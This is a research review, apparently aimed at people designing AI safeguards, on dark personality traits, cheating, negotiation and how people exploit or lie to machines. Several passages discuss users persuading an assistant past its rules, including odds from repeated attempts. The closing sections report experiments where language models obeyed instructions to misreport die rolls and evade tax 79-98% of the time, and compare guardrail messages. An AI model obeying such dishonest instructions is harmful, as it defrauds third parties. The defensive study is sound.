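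Overall, the warning cut the odds of cheating almost in half. If it did so for everyone, the cheating rate in a group high in psychopathy might fall from 25% without a warning to about 15% with one. That would still be higher than other people's rate, and the correlation between psychopathy and cheating would hardly change.

In Jones and Paulhus's study, psychopathy correlated with cheating at 0.17 without the warning and 0.15 with it. They found no sign that the warning's effect depended on people's psychopathy scores (p = 0.72). The study was too small to rule out a moderate difference, but it doesn't show that psychopaths are undeterred.

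The Zurich trust game provides some independent evidence that Machiavellian people respond to threats, but it did not measure psychopathy, so it cannot show whether the two traits differ in this respect.

The stakes in the coin-flip study were also small. People risked their reputation on the site for a bonus of 25 cents, and 10% of them did so despite an explicit warning. Someone who wants something valuable from an assistant might accept a larger risk. They might also take a threat from an AI monitor more or less seriously than one from human researchers.

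### The ego depletion study

In their third study, Jones and Paulhus tried to make cautious Machiavellian people reckless. They relied on ego depletion, the theory that mental effort uses up a limited supply of self-control. All 501 participants watched a three-minute interview in a foreign language, and 193 of them had to ignore the English subtitles. Everyone then did the coin-flip task.

Machiavellianism predicted cheating more strongly among people who had ignored the subtitles than among the others (p = 0.03). Psychopathy showed no such difference. Jones and Paulhus took this to mean that Machiavellian people want to cheat as much as people high in psychopathy do, but normally stop themselves.

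Ego depletion has a poor replication record. A replication in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants found an average effect close to zero (Hagger et al., 2016), and another in 36 laboratories with about 3,500 participants also found a tiny effect (Vohs et al., 2021). Jones and Paulhus acknowledged early doubts about the theory, but replied that their own sample was large and that depletion might affect only people already inclined to behave badly.

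A p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence for an effect that much larger replications could not find, even though a large sample makes a chance result less likely. Ignoring the subtitles also had no significant effect on cheating overall (p = 0.23).

The design does not fit the conclusion well either. The abstract presents this study as evidence that Machiavellian people cheat under high risk when their self-control is low, but the description of the method mentions no warning. In the first two studies, people high in Machiavellianism cheated more than others whenever there was no warning, even without depleted self-control, and the theory does not explain why they would have needed depletion in the third.

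### Do the traits predict different kinds of lie?

Roeser, McGregor and colleagues (2016) drew the distinction differently in *The Dark Triad of personality and unethical behavior*. They concluded that Machiavellian people prefer elaborate lies, while people high in psychopathy prefer quick ones. Their evidence was an online experiment with 195 people, mostly female students, who could win a shopping voucher.

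In one task, participants chose which of two messages to send to another player, who did not exist. The false message could raise the sender's voucher from €5 to €7 and cut the other player's from €15 to €5. Forty-three people (22%) sent it. Each extra point on the five-point Machiavellianism scale roughly doubled the odds of lying, while psychopathy made no significant difference.

In the other task, participants saw 20 grids of numbers and had 15 seconds to find two numbers in each that added up to 10. Every grid they claimed to have solved added €2.50 to the voucher, but seven of the grids had no solution. On average, people falsely claimed to have solved 1.15 of the seven. Psychopathy predicted the number of false claims, but Machiavellianism did not.

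Roeser and colleagues did not test whether the two traits differed in either task, and the ranges of plausible effects overlapped. The supposedly elaborate lie also took only one click on a ready-made message. Unlike a false claim about a grid, the false message takes money from another person, and that difference could matter just as much.

The two traits also predicted lying about the number of wins equally well in Jones and Paulhus's fourth study. That lie required people to remember the true number and report a different one later, so it should have suited Machiavellian people better.

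Roeser and colleagues also hypothesized that people would cheat more in the evening, after a day of effort had worn down their self-control. They found no difference in cheating between morning and evening, but this is only weak evidence against the idea because participants chose when to take part.

False claims in a puzzle task are not always lies. Gerlach and colleagues note that people may wrongly believe they have found a solution. Someone who cares little about instructions may also click "found" without really looking, and there is some evidence that people high in psychopathy show this kind of carelessness.

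In *Dark versus light personality types and moral choice*, Dickinson asked more than 2,400 people in the United States and Britain to flip a coin ten times at home and paid them 15 cents for each head they reported. People with higher combined scores on the dark traits reported more heads, but each trait alone was only a marginal predictor.

Dickinson then looked at how long people had taken. In an earlier laboratory experiment, where staff could see participants flipping the coin, only about 1% had finished within 43 seconds. He therefore assumed that anyone who took less than 45 seconds at home had not flipped a coin ten times.

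People high in psychopathy or sadism were more likely to be this fast. The link between dark traits and skipping the flips also held among people who reported five heads or fewer and so were probably not lying for money. Dickinson had not planned this analysis, but it suggests that some apparent cheating by people high in psychopathy is just a failure to do the task.

### Cheating at university

Jones and Jones reviewed 23 studies of dark traits and academic misconduct, including plagiarism, exam cheating and cheating with AI. Psychopathy had the most consistent links with misconduct, and the links with narcissism were weaker. Machiavellianism was linked to plagiarism and some other kinds of cheating, but not consistently to contract cheating, in which students get someone else to do their work, usually for money. Contract cheating takes preparation and is hard to detect, so Machiavellian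 people should favour it if they are careful planners.

Surveys of student cheating measure willingness to admit cheating as well as cheating itself, so their results can differ from those of studies that caught students cheating. People who readily describe themselves as callous rule-breakers may also be more willing to admit that they cheated. The questions can also overlap, because psychopathy questionnaires already ask about breaking rules.

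Observed behaviour avoids these problems, but fewer researchers have measured it. When Jones and Paulhus began their studies, they knew of only two earlier studies that had tested the Dark Triad against observed dishonesty. Work on single traits goes back further. According to Roeser and colleagues, research by Nathanson and colleagues (2006) and Williams and colleagues (2010) linked psychopathy to copying in exams and Machiavellianism to plagiarism. Nathanson and colleagues used a behavioural measure of cheating.

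That pattern fits the distinction between impulsive and planned cheating better than the contract cheating results do. However, plagiarism can also be a last-minute decision, so the type of offence is only a rough guide to how much planning it involved.

### Do the dark traits add anything to Honesty-Humility?

Heck and colleagues reanalysed 16 studies with 4,855 participants, most of whom could earn about €5 by lying about a private outcome, such as a die roll or coin flip. They estimated that 26% of people were willing to lie, with a plausible range of 19 to 34%.

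Honesty-Humility was by far the best predictor of whether people would lie. About 38% of people one standard deviation below average in Honesty-Humility were willing to lie, compared with 15% of people one standard deviation above average. The link was just as strong when people had filled in the questionnaire at least two weeks before the task, so they were probably not just trying to be consistent with their earlier answers. Once the model included Honesty-Humility, no other broad personality dimension clearly improved the prediction, except possibly openness, which had a weak effect in one analysis.

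The reanalysis also tested two predictions that resemble the supposed difference between psychopathy and Machiavellianism. The first was that people low in Honesty-Humility would cheat more if they were also low in conscientiousness, and so more impulsive. The second was that they would cheat less if they were anxious, because they would fear the consequences. Neither prediction held. The data were 14 times more likely if the first effect did not exist than if it did, and 23 times more likely if the second did not exist than if it did.

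*Filling in the missing pieces* (Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck, 2025) covers the dark traits, which Heck and colleagues did not study. Its 1,916 participants completed two paid tasks about five weeks apart. Machiavellianism, psychopathy, narcissism and sadism all predicted dishonesty, but almost entirely through the core they share. Only narcissism added to the prediction beyond that core, and the addition was slight.

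Impulsivity and self-control did not predict dishonesty in this study. Neither did lie scales, which psychologists use to spot people who describe themselves unrealistically well in questionnaires.

Hilbig and colleagues again found that Honesty-Humility was the strongest and most consistent predictor. Low Honesty-Humility overlaps heavily with the dark core, so adding a Machiavellianism or psychopathy score to a person's Honesty-Humility score would probably do little to improve predictions of their readiness to cheat. However, Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues (2021), in *Theoretical and empirical dissociations*, report differences between the two.

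The tendency to cheat is also fairly stable. Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2024), in *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, measured dishonesty in 1,916 people three times, up to three years apart. They found it notably consistent, which they attribute to personality.

These larger studies make it unlikely that Machiavellianism and psychopathy lead to very different amounts of cheating when there is no penalty, but they cannot rule out a difference when cheaters risk being punished. Impulsivity might matter only when people face a penalty that a more patient person would avoid, and cheating on a private die roll carries no penalty. Of the experiments described here, only Jones and Paulhus's second study threatened people with a penalty.

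## How they negotiate and persuade, in person and in text

People in a cheating task only have to report a false result, but negotiators have to get agreement from someone who can ask questions, make a counteroffer or walk away. By inference, a user who tries to argue an assistant out of a rule is more like a negotiator than like someone misreporting a die roll.

### Claiming value and creating value

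Negotiators can claim value by taking a larger share of what there is to divide, or create value by finding terms that leave more to divide. *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation* (Barry and Friedman, 1998) calls bargaining distributive when one side's gain is the other's loss, and integrative when both sides can gain. Most negotiations combine distributive and integrative bargaining.

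Suppose the owner of a small firm will accept no less than €100,000 for it, and a buyer will pay no more than €130,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and their gains always add up to €30,000. Now suppose the buyer would pay another €20,000 to have the owner stay on for six months as an adviser, and staying would cost the owner €8,000 in lost time. Adding this to the deal raises the total gain by €12,000.

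| Deal | Owner gains | Buyer gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| €115,000, owner leaves | €15,000 | €15,000 | €30,000 |
| €120,000, owner leaves | €20,000 | €10,000 | €30,000 |
| €129,000, owner stays six months | €21,000 | €21,000 | €42,000 |

An owner who bargains hard over price alone and gets two-thirds of the €30,000 earns less than one who gets half of the €42,000. But the owner and buyer can find the better deal only if one of them reveals information, which is risky. If the buyer admits to wanting advice, for example, the owner can charge more for it. Hiding information and pressing for concessions therefore help a negotiator claim value but make it harder to create.

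*Negotiating with Difficult Personalities and “Dark” Personality Traits*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, describes a 2015 study by Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues. They paired undergraduate business students to negotiate the sale of a family business, with some value to claim and some to create. Students high in psychopathy claimed more value than others but were worse at creating it. These effects largely cancelled out, so they did about as well overall as everyone else. Students high in Machiavellianism did not claim more value than others.

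The students filled in the personality questionnaires for a class assignment two months after the negotiation. After that long, they are unlikely to have described themselves as ruthless just because they had bargained hard.

Someone who wants something a safeguard forbids is in a different position from these students, because the operator gains nothing by giving way and there is little joint value to create. This suggests that the weakness that offset the students' advantage would hurt such a user very little. The Program on Negotiation also warns that a selfish style can become a liability over time if it prevents trust from developing, but that matters less to a user with no lasting relationship with the operator.

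### Whether Machiavellian people bargain better

Studies of Machiavellianism and bargaining have contradicted one another for decades. According to Barry and Friedman, Fry (1985) found that high scorers on Machiavellianism got better results than low scorers, while Greenhalgh and Neslin (1983) found that high scorers did worse. Critics blamed differences between the simulated negotiations, overly simple simulations, and too little attention to the negotiators' circumstances.

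Barry and Friedman tested broad personality dimensions, rather than single traits such as Machiavellianism, in graduate management students with an average of three to four years of work experience. Agreeable and extraverted students did worse in distributive bargaining. Barry and Friedman had expected this partly because of anchoring, in which an opening offer shifts the other side's idea of a reasonable price towards it. They reasoned that people who care about getting on with the other side pay more attention to that side's offer and less to their own plans.

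People high in the dark traits tend to be disagreeable, so this result suggests they should have an edge when haggling over a price. But the edge may be small among strongly motivated people. Personality made less difference among students who had set themselves ambitious goals, perhaps because people who badly want a result bargain hard regardless of personality.

*On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence* (Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein, 2013), a meta-analysis, found that many personality traits predict how negotiations turn out. Researchers had long believed that personality hardly affects negotiation, a belief the paper traced to an early review of limited data. It remains unclear whether Machiavellianism helps or hurts negotiators, and the ten Brinke study adds another result in which it made no difference to how much value negotiators claimed.

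### Face to face and online

People usually type to an AI assistant, so it matters whether manipulative people are as persuasive in writing as in person. Woodworth, Black and colleagues tested this in *The dark side of negotiation* (2016) with 206 participants working in pairs. The participants were Canadian university students who took part between October 2013 and February 2014, according to UBC Okanagan News' *Manipulators less convincing online than in person, UBC research shows* (2016).

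The researchers randomly assigned the students to negotiate either face to face or by computer in real time. In each pair, one student played the buyer of two concert tickets and the other played the seller. They had 20 minutes to reach a decision, and each tried to get their own best financial result. The bargain was hypothetical and purely competitive, so nobody could do well by increasing the total value to be shared.

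Students who scored higher on the dark traits negotiated better face to face than online. Online, they were 12.5% less successful than students with lower scores. Woodworth thinks charm and intimidation depend on body language and other cues that text removes. He told UBC Okanagan News that removing those cues makes such people easier to "smoke out".

The experiment measured who got the better deal, not whether anyone recognised the manipulators. Because one side's gain in a competitive bargain is the other's loss, manipulative people may have been less convincing online, or their partners may have found it easier to refuse someone they could not see. If text helped the partners by reducing social pressure, there is no particular reason to expect it to help an AI assistant.

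The size of the effect is also uncertain, because experiments that can reliably detect only large effects tend to overestimate the ones they find. If about half the students negotiated in each medium, an experiment of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the media only if the correlation between dark traits and success differed by about 0.4. That is a large difference in a field where 0.2 is a typical correlation. Even this calculation overstates the experiment's sensitivity, because it treats the two members of a pair as independent.

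Research on negotiators in general gives little reason to expect that using text changes results much. Lipp and Mohnen (2024) list some studies in which people earned more face to face than electronically, and others that found no significant difference. One of the studies they cite compared negotiating in person with negotiating by video, telephone and computer messages. Negotiators took longer in media that carried fewer cues and collaborated more in those that carried more, but their results did not differ.

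Lisa Crossley, one of Woodworth's co-authors, tested deception more directly in her thesis, *The influence of the Dark Triad and communication medium on deceptive outcomes* (2016). She had 204 psychology and business students work in pairs on a decision-making task, either in person or by computer. She randomly chose one member of each pair to be the deceiver, who tried to persuade the other in order to improve their own chances of winning a $500 raffle.

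Deceivers high in psychopathy or narcissism were less successful online, but only at the very highest scores. Machiavellianism did not show this pattern. Crossley also analysed what people said and wrote, and found that those high in psychopathy or Machiavellianism used more guarded language.

The thesis only partly supports the ticket study. There were 102 deceivers, so if half of them were online, there can have been only a dozen or so high scorers in that half. The high scorers were typically business students, who may have differed from the psychology students in other ways, such as how hard they tried to win. Both studies also came from the same research group, and no other team appears to have replicated either.

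Even if the effect is real, lack of charm in writing may matter less with an AI assistant. The students had 20 minutes with one partner, who had their own interests to protect, while a user can often take as long as they like, rewrite a message until it sounds right, and start a new conversation after a refusal. Customers have already talked an AI shopkeeper into losses by text. It would therefore be risky to assume that a text interface protects an assistant from manipulative people.

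### Unethical tactics, gain and dependence

*People with dark personalities more likely to use unethical tactics in negotiations* (Dolan, 2025) describes two studies by Sujit Sekhar and Nishant Uppal of what affects how honest negotiators choose to be. The researchers measured the "dark core" that the dark traits share.

The first study surveyed 283 managers in India, in two sessions three weeks apart. Managers with higher dark core scores were more likely to report each of five kinds of unethical tactic:

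- overly competitive bargaining
- false promises
- misrepresenting facts
- attacking the other side's professional network
- gathering information improperly

The link was weaker among managers who placed more value on their relationships.

In the second study, 221 postgraduate business students imagined being a supervisor negotiating with a subordinate. They read nine scenarios, which combined three levels of dependence between the two people with three possible gains from unethical tactics (30%, 60% or 90% of the supervisor's earnings). For each scenario, the students rated on a six-point scale how likely they would be to use such tactics.

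Students were more willing to use unethical tactics when the gain was larger, and less willing when their future success depended more on the subordinate. This dependence mattered less to students with high dark core scores, especially when the gain was large. At the highest gains, these students were willing to behave unethically even towards someone they would need later.

These findings rest on what people said they would do, and nobody in the second study gained or lost anything by their answers. The students also knew in advance what would vary between the scenarios, so they could easily see which answers would look consistent. The meta-analysis of money games found stronger links with the dark traits when the money was hypothetical, so the true effects may be smaller, though their direction is plausible. By inference, a user who could easily switch to another assistant or open a new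 account would be in a situation close to the low-dependence scenarios, where students were most willing to cheat.

Rapport can also make negotiators behave less ethically. *The Dark Side of Rapport* reports three experiments in which the two sides' core needs conflicted, so they could reach a deal only if at least one of them behaved unethically, for example by lying. Negotiators with high rapport were more likely to behave unethically, whether the rapport came from meeting face to face instead of negotiating by computer, or from a short exercise beforehand.

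The researchers then reminded some negotiators beforehand that their actions could have lasting effects on their reputation. The reminder reduced the unethical behaviour that came with rapport, but not the accompanying satisfaction and trust. It threatened no specific penalty, unlike the warning about random checks in the coin-flip experiment.

These results are about negotiators in general, so they do not show how people high in the dark traits would respond to such a reminder. A reminder about reputation should also have less force for an anonymous user, who has little reputation to lose. This is an inference from how the reminder is supposed to work.

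The rapport experiments also suggest another explanation for the ticket study's results. If people lie more readily in person, manipulative students may have done better there partly because they lied more, not only because their lies were more convincing.

### More skilled liars, or only more willing ones?

Researchers have often assumed that people who like to manipulate others are good at it. Complex deception seems to require intelligence, so intelligence was an obvious thing to check. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* combined 143 studies that measured both intelligence test performance and at least one of the three traits.

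| Trait | Average correlation with intelligence | Plausible range | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.07 | 1,901 |
| Psychopathy | −0.08 | −0.10 to −0.05 | 34,253 |
| Narcissism | 0.02 | −0.01 to 0.06 | 2,634 |

None of these correlations is large enough to matter in practice. Verbal ability, which might help someone tell a convincing story, had no special link to the traits. Psychopathy's slight negative correlation with intelligence came mainly from its impulsive, rule-breaking side. Superficial charm and the tendency to manipulate people were unrelated to intelligence.

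There is much less evidence on Machiavellianism than on psychopathy, with 15 results compared with 152. The meta-analysis also pooled the original data from seven studies, covering 966 people with mostly high scores on the Psychopathy Checklist, and found a correlation of −0.32. This is inconsistent with the figure based on more than a hundred studies, and the difference is unexplained. Seven datasets are a weaker basis, but neither figure suggests that people high in psychopathy are unusually clever.

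However, intelligence may not be the skill that matters. In Barry and Friedman's experiments, more intelligent students reached better joint outcomes in integrative bargaining but had no advantage in distributive bargaining, so someone of average intelligence could still be good at extracting concessions. Social intelligence might be more relevant, but there is almost no research on how it relates to the Dark Triad.

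Success at work is another indirect test. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior*, combined 245 samples of 43,907 people in total and found that those higher in Machiavellianism and psychopathy tended to perform worse at their jobs. In a study described in the Society for Personality and Social Psychology's *Best hedge fund managers are not psychopaths or narcissists*, ten Brinke and colleagues compared the personalities of 101 hedge fund managers with their financial returns from 2005 to 2015. Psychopathic traits did not improve their returns and may have reduced them.

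Both results count against the idea that ruthless people generally do better than others, but neither is strong evidence about skill in deception. A gifted liar could still do a job badly through laziness or quarrels with colleagues, and investment returns depend more on choosing investments than on persuading people.

Lying might also take manipulative people less effort. Liars normally have to keep the truth in mind, hold it back and produce something else, which slows them down. In *Inhibition and cognitive workload during deception about planned behavior*, Scheuble-Cabrera, Voltz and Beauducel (2026) used electrodes on the scalp to look for differences in this effort.

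Their 114 participants first rated how much they wanted to do various things, such as getting married or learning an instrument. About three days later, they saw the items they had felt most strongly about and pressed a button to say whether they planned to do each one. They had to answer truthfully in some blocks and lie in others.

People took an average of 1,103 milliseconds to lie and 826 to tell the truth, and they made more mistakes when they lied. Lies and truthful answers also differed in two patterns of brain activity, one linked to conflict between possible responses and the other to mental workload. None of these differences depended significantly on Machiavellianism, which the researchers measured with two questionnaires.

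A third pattern, linked to keeping track of one's goals, showed weak evidence of a difference (p = 0.07). The gap between lying and telling the truth tended to be smaller in people with higher Machiavellianism scores, but only on some measures. An experiment with 114 people would also miss a true correlation of 0.2 about 40% of the time, so it cannot rule out a modest advantage.

The participants lied because the researchers told them to, and nothing depended on whether anyone believed them. The experiment therefore measured the mental work of producing a lie, not how convincing the lies were or how people feel about lying when they have a choice. Earlier studies cited by Scheuble-Cabrera and colleagues did find that people high in Machiavellianism lie more often, feel less guilty about it, say it takes them less effort and rate themselves as better liars. Apart from the recordings, there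 is little evidence that they are better liars, and Crossley's deceivers showed no sign of it online.

The evidence so far suggests more strongly that manipulative people are willing to manipulate than that they are skilled at it. This should only partly reassure someone designing a safeguard, because willingness can make up for a lack of skill when attempts take little effort. Suppose each attempt to talk an assistant past a rule has an independent 5% chance of success, whoever makes it. A user who gives up after one refusal has a 5% chance of getting through, but one willing to try ten different stories has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

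## How people treat machines compared with other people

It helps to know how people in general change their behaviour when dealing with a machine before asking what a manipulative person would do to an AI assistant. Researchers have compared how people treat humans and machines in three relevant situations: exploiting a cooperative partner, lying, and getting another party to cheat on their behalf.

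### Exploiting a cooperative partner

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments in which nearly 2,000 online workers played money games with either an anonymous person or an AI agent. In the first experiments, the researchers described the AI as being developed to reason much as humans do. They set it to cooperate as often as human players had in the same role.

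In the trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player could then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. A point was worth 2 cents, so betraying the first player earned the second player an extra 60 cents.

Among second players whose partner had trusted them, 75% shared the points when the partner was human, but only 34% did when the partner was an AI. They had not expected the AI to be less cooperative, since 83% had predicted that it would trust them, compared with 79% for a human.

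The table shows how often people cooperated, and how often they expected their partner to.

| Game and role | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
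| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

Chicken resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that both players get nothing if both defect. In the stag hunt, a player who defects against a cooperative partner gets 50 points instead of 100 and leaves the partner with nothing. Only someone who cares more about beating the partner than about earning money would do that. Cooperation with the AI fell only slightly in the stag hunt. People mainly exploited the AI when they could gain from it, so a wish to beat machines does not explain the other results.

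Karpus and colleagues also designed a game in which the partner took a risk to benefit the player, with nothing extra to gain. The player could then split $2 equally or keep all of it. 43% of players split the money with a human partner, compared with 22% with an AI. Those who kept everything felt much less guilty when the partner was an AI.

The evidence is strongest for the second player in the trust game, where the gap was far too large to be chance. The gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken had p-values just under 0.03 in one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would give about 0.05. When the researchers repeated the trust game and Chicken with new descriptions of the AI, people still exploited it in the trust game. In Chicken they cooperated more than before, which Karpus and colleagues attributed partly to greater caution during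 the pandemic.

The effect is therefore clearest when people know that their partner has already cooperated. By inference, an assistant is in a similar position, because users know that it will usually try to help.

The trust game gap is also large compared with the effect of personality. The pooled correlation of −0.20 between Machiavellianism and how much trustees return would produce a gap of about 13 percentage points between the more and less Machiavellian halves of a population. Replacing a human partner with an AI produced a gap of 41 points in the trust game, but only 13 points in the prisoner's dilemma, which is much closer to the effect of Machiavellianism.

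However, exploiting the AI in most of these games hurt nobody. A program has no use for points, and someone who takes them from it may still be considerate towards people. In some of the repeated experiments, the researchers told players that the AI was earning money for an institution, and players still exploited it in the trust game. Exploiting the AI did not harm an identifiable person in any of the experiments. Misuse of an assistant can have real victims, and users who think of those victims may hold back more than these players did.

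### Differences between countries and between labels

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of the 604 Americans who had played the games earlier.

| Game and role | Country | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
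|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game, second player | Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Japan | 41% | 42% |

Among second players in the trust game and people who expected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, 69% of Japanese participants cooperated with humans and 61% with AI. This gap is smaller than the one in the United States (p = 0.008). The researchers describe the tendency to exploit AI as absent in Japan, but their data can't show that, because a study of this size would detect a true gap this small only 23% of the time.

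Guilt followed the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, compared with 1.5 for those who had exploited a person. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI averaged 2.5. Guilt may have restrained the Japanese players, but the researchers asked about it only after the game and did not manipulate it, so it may not be the cause.

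People can also exploit AI more than they exploit other people, while cooperating with it almost as often. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025), 402 people played the prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI. They cooperated 51% of the time with humans and 48% of the time with AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants also reported what they expected their partner to do. This distinguishes people who expected defection, and may have defected only to protect themselves, from people who exploited a partner they expected to cooperate.

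By this measure, people exploited their partner in about 15% of choices with humans and 21% with AI. They defected to protect themselves in about 35% of choices with humans and 31% with AI. Each person made several choices, but the statistical tests seem to treat those choices as independent, so the results are less certain than the very small p-value for the change in motives suggests.

Bazazi and colleagues also gave the partners genders. Whether human or AI, partners labelled female received the most cooperation (59%) and those labelled male the least (40%). This 19-point gap is much larger than the one between humans and AI, though only an icon and a few words indicated gender. Cooperation rates from any one of these experiments may therefore depend heavily on how the researchers presented the AI.

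### Lying to a machine

Lying usually breaks a rule, unlike exploiting a partner in a money game. *Honesty in the Digital Age* (2018) reports two experiments with 866 people who could cheat for money. They cheated significantly more when dealing with a machine than with a person, whether or not the machine had human features.

In *Would I lie to you?*, Biener and Waeber (2024) paid people according to the result they reported from a private random draw. Participants reported in a chat to either a chatbot or a person. The researchers also varied how much the chatbot or person showed signs of agency, meaning signs of acting and responding independently. These signs made people more honest with humans but not with chatbots.

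Some people reported their result on an ordinary online form instead, and they were as honest as those who chatted with a person. A form has no human listener who could disapprove either, so the lack of one cannot be the whole reason people lie to chatbots. Forms may remind people of official declarations, while a chatbot may seem less serious, but the experiment did not test this.

Much of the other research comes from marketing and concerns how customers treat AI service staff. Espartel, Rohden and Araújo (2026), in *No one is watching*, asked people in Britain to imagine that a shop's online chat had mistakenly given them an extra £200 off a laptop. The chat was run by either an employee called Alex or an AI chatbot. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated their intention to keep the money at 5.4 with the chatbot and 4.7 with Alex.

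Espartel and colleagues attribute the difference to perceived social judgment, or how much people feel that someone is forming a moral opinion of them. They measured this partly by asking people whether they would worry about making a bad impression on the service agent. People felt much less judged by the chatbot, and those who felt less judged were more willing to keep the money.

In another experiment, the researchers first had some participants write about a time they worried about being judged. This did not make them feel more judged by the chatbot. Reminding users that someone might think badly of them may therefore do little to keep them honest with an AI.

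There are several reasons to treat the effect on dishonesty itself with caution:

- Nobody could actually gain or lose the £200.
- The p-values for the pilot study and three experiments were 0.042, 0.048, 0.034 and 0.070, which is weak support for a difference.
- When the third experiment asked people to choose between keeping the money and reporting the mistake, their choices did not differ reliably between Alex and the chatbot (p = 0.43).
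- The averages and spreads reported for the second experiment are impossible on the 7-point scale it supposedly used, so there may be an error or an unexplained change of scale.
- Alex apologised and replied personally, while the chatbot followed a protocol. People may have reported the mistake because they liked Alex, or kept quiet less often because they thought Alex might have to answer for the loss.

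Other researchers offer different explanations. In *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*, Kim, Lee and colleagues argue that people expect to feel less guilty after cheating an AI, and found a weaker effect when the AI seemed more human. *Unethical Consumer Behavior Following Artificial Intelligence Agent Encounters* reports that people behave worse towards an AI presented as a servant than towards one presented as a partner. It attributes this to moral disengagement, the habit of finding reasons why one's usual standards do not apply.

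These explanations could all be partly right, but they lead to different predictions about whether people would lie less to a human-like assistant. Human features made no difference in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, and signs of agency in Biener and Waeber's chatbot did not reduce lying. Both experiments had money at stake, whereas most of the evidence on servant and partner roles comes from imagined scenarios and is a weaker basis for designing a safeguard.

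*Tell me the truth* (2027) finds that customers give more honest feedback to service robots than to human employees, because they worry less about hurting a robot's feelings. The effect shrinks when the robot seems more capable of emotion. By inference, users probably tell an assistant fewer polite lies than they tell a person, but more lies to get something they want.

### Getting a machine to cheat

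A user can also ask an assistant to be dishonest towards somebody else. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people. They looked at what people ask for and whether human and machine agents carry out those requests.

In the first experiment, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned the sum of the reported numbers in cents. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other groups had a simple computer program report for them, and each group instructed it in a different way.

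| Who reported, and how people instructed it | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| People reported their own rolls | Every report matched the roll | 95% |
| Program, with a rule for each number | Every rule matched the roll | About 75% |
| Program, with a choice of three training datasets | Choosing the accurate dataset | About 50% |
| Program, with a goal set on a dial | Choosing "maximize accuracy" | About 15% |

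Far fewer people lied about their own die rolls than in most cheating tasks, probably because the die appeared on a screen where the researchers could have recorded it. Köbis and colleagues think many people want to profit from a lie without seeing themselves as liars. Turning a dial towards profit lets them do that, because they never have to tell the program what to misreport.

That explanation is incomplete, because honesty still fell from 95% to about 75% when people wrote rules, even though writing a rule that turns a two into a six is as explicit as lying in person. The researchers had not expected this drop.

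The 15% figure also partly reflects how the researchers scored the dial. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so someone who picked a setting at random would have been scored as honest 14% of the time. The difference between the groups is still real, since the results held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the program. About half did, whichever method was offered, and their honesty rates were similar. The researchers had expected more people to delegate when the instructions could be vague, but people did not seem to seek out that opportunity.

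In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, as users of an assistant mostly do, for both a human agent and an AI chatbot. About 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating. The study found no reliable evidence that people asked the chatbot to cheat more often than the human (p = 0.12).

A fourth study used a tax game in which people earned money by sorting numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of it to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted machine agents to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but reliable difference.

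Another experiment let people choose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. This suggests that some users may switch to whichever assistant refuses least often.

### Whether the agent obeys

Human agents were much less likely than machine agents to follow dishonest instructions, even though Köbis and colleagues paid the humans more if they complied. When told to cheat as much as possible, about 40% of human agents obeyed in the die-roll task, compared with about 95% of machine agents. In the tax game, the figures were 26% and 61%.

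In the tax game, people refused to cheat no more often than machines did, but they were more likely to cheat only partly. When told to declare nothing, 35% of human agents and 35% of machine agents declared all the income. The remaining machine agents nearly always declared nothing, while 39% of the human agents declared part of the income. An operator who replaces staff with an assistant may therefore lose both the people who would refuse, as in the die-roll task, and those who would cheat only partly.

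The researchers tested the language models GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. In the die-roll task, Llama obeyed 79% of the instructions to cheat fully, and the others each obeyed 98%. Developers have since replaced all four models, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current assistants would obey. The comparison of guardrails (messages that tell the model how to behave) is more likely to remain useful.

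Köbis and colleagues wrote three such messages. The general one reminded the model that dishonesty and harm go against fairness and integrity. The specific one pointed out that misreporting a die roll is dishonest. The prohibition read, "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." The researchers put each message either in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's message.

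The prohibition at the end of the user's message worked best in both tasks. In the die-roll task, it cut the odds of obeying the request by more than 99%, which would lower the four models' average rate from 93% to roughly 10%.

GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating with any of the three messages in either position. The three newer models kept cheating in most cases unless the prohibition was at the end of the user's message. In the tax game, the other messages also worked fairly well in that position, except with Llama. The specific message had no detectable effect in the system prompt (p = 0.32).

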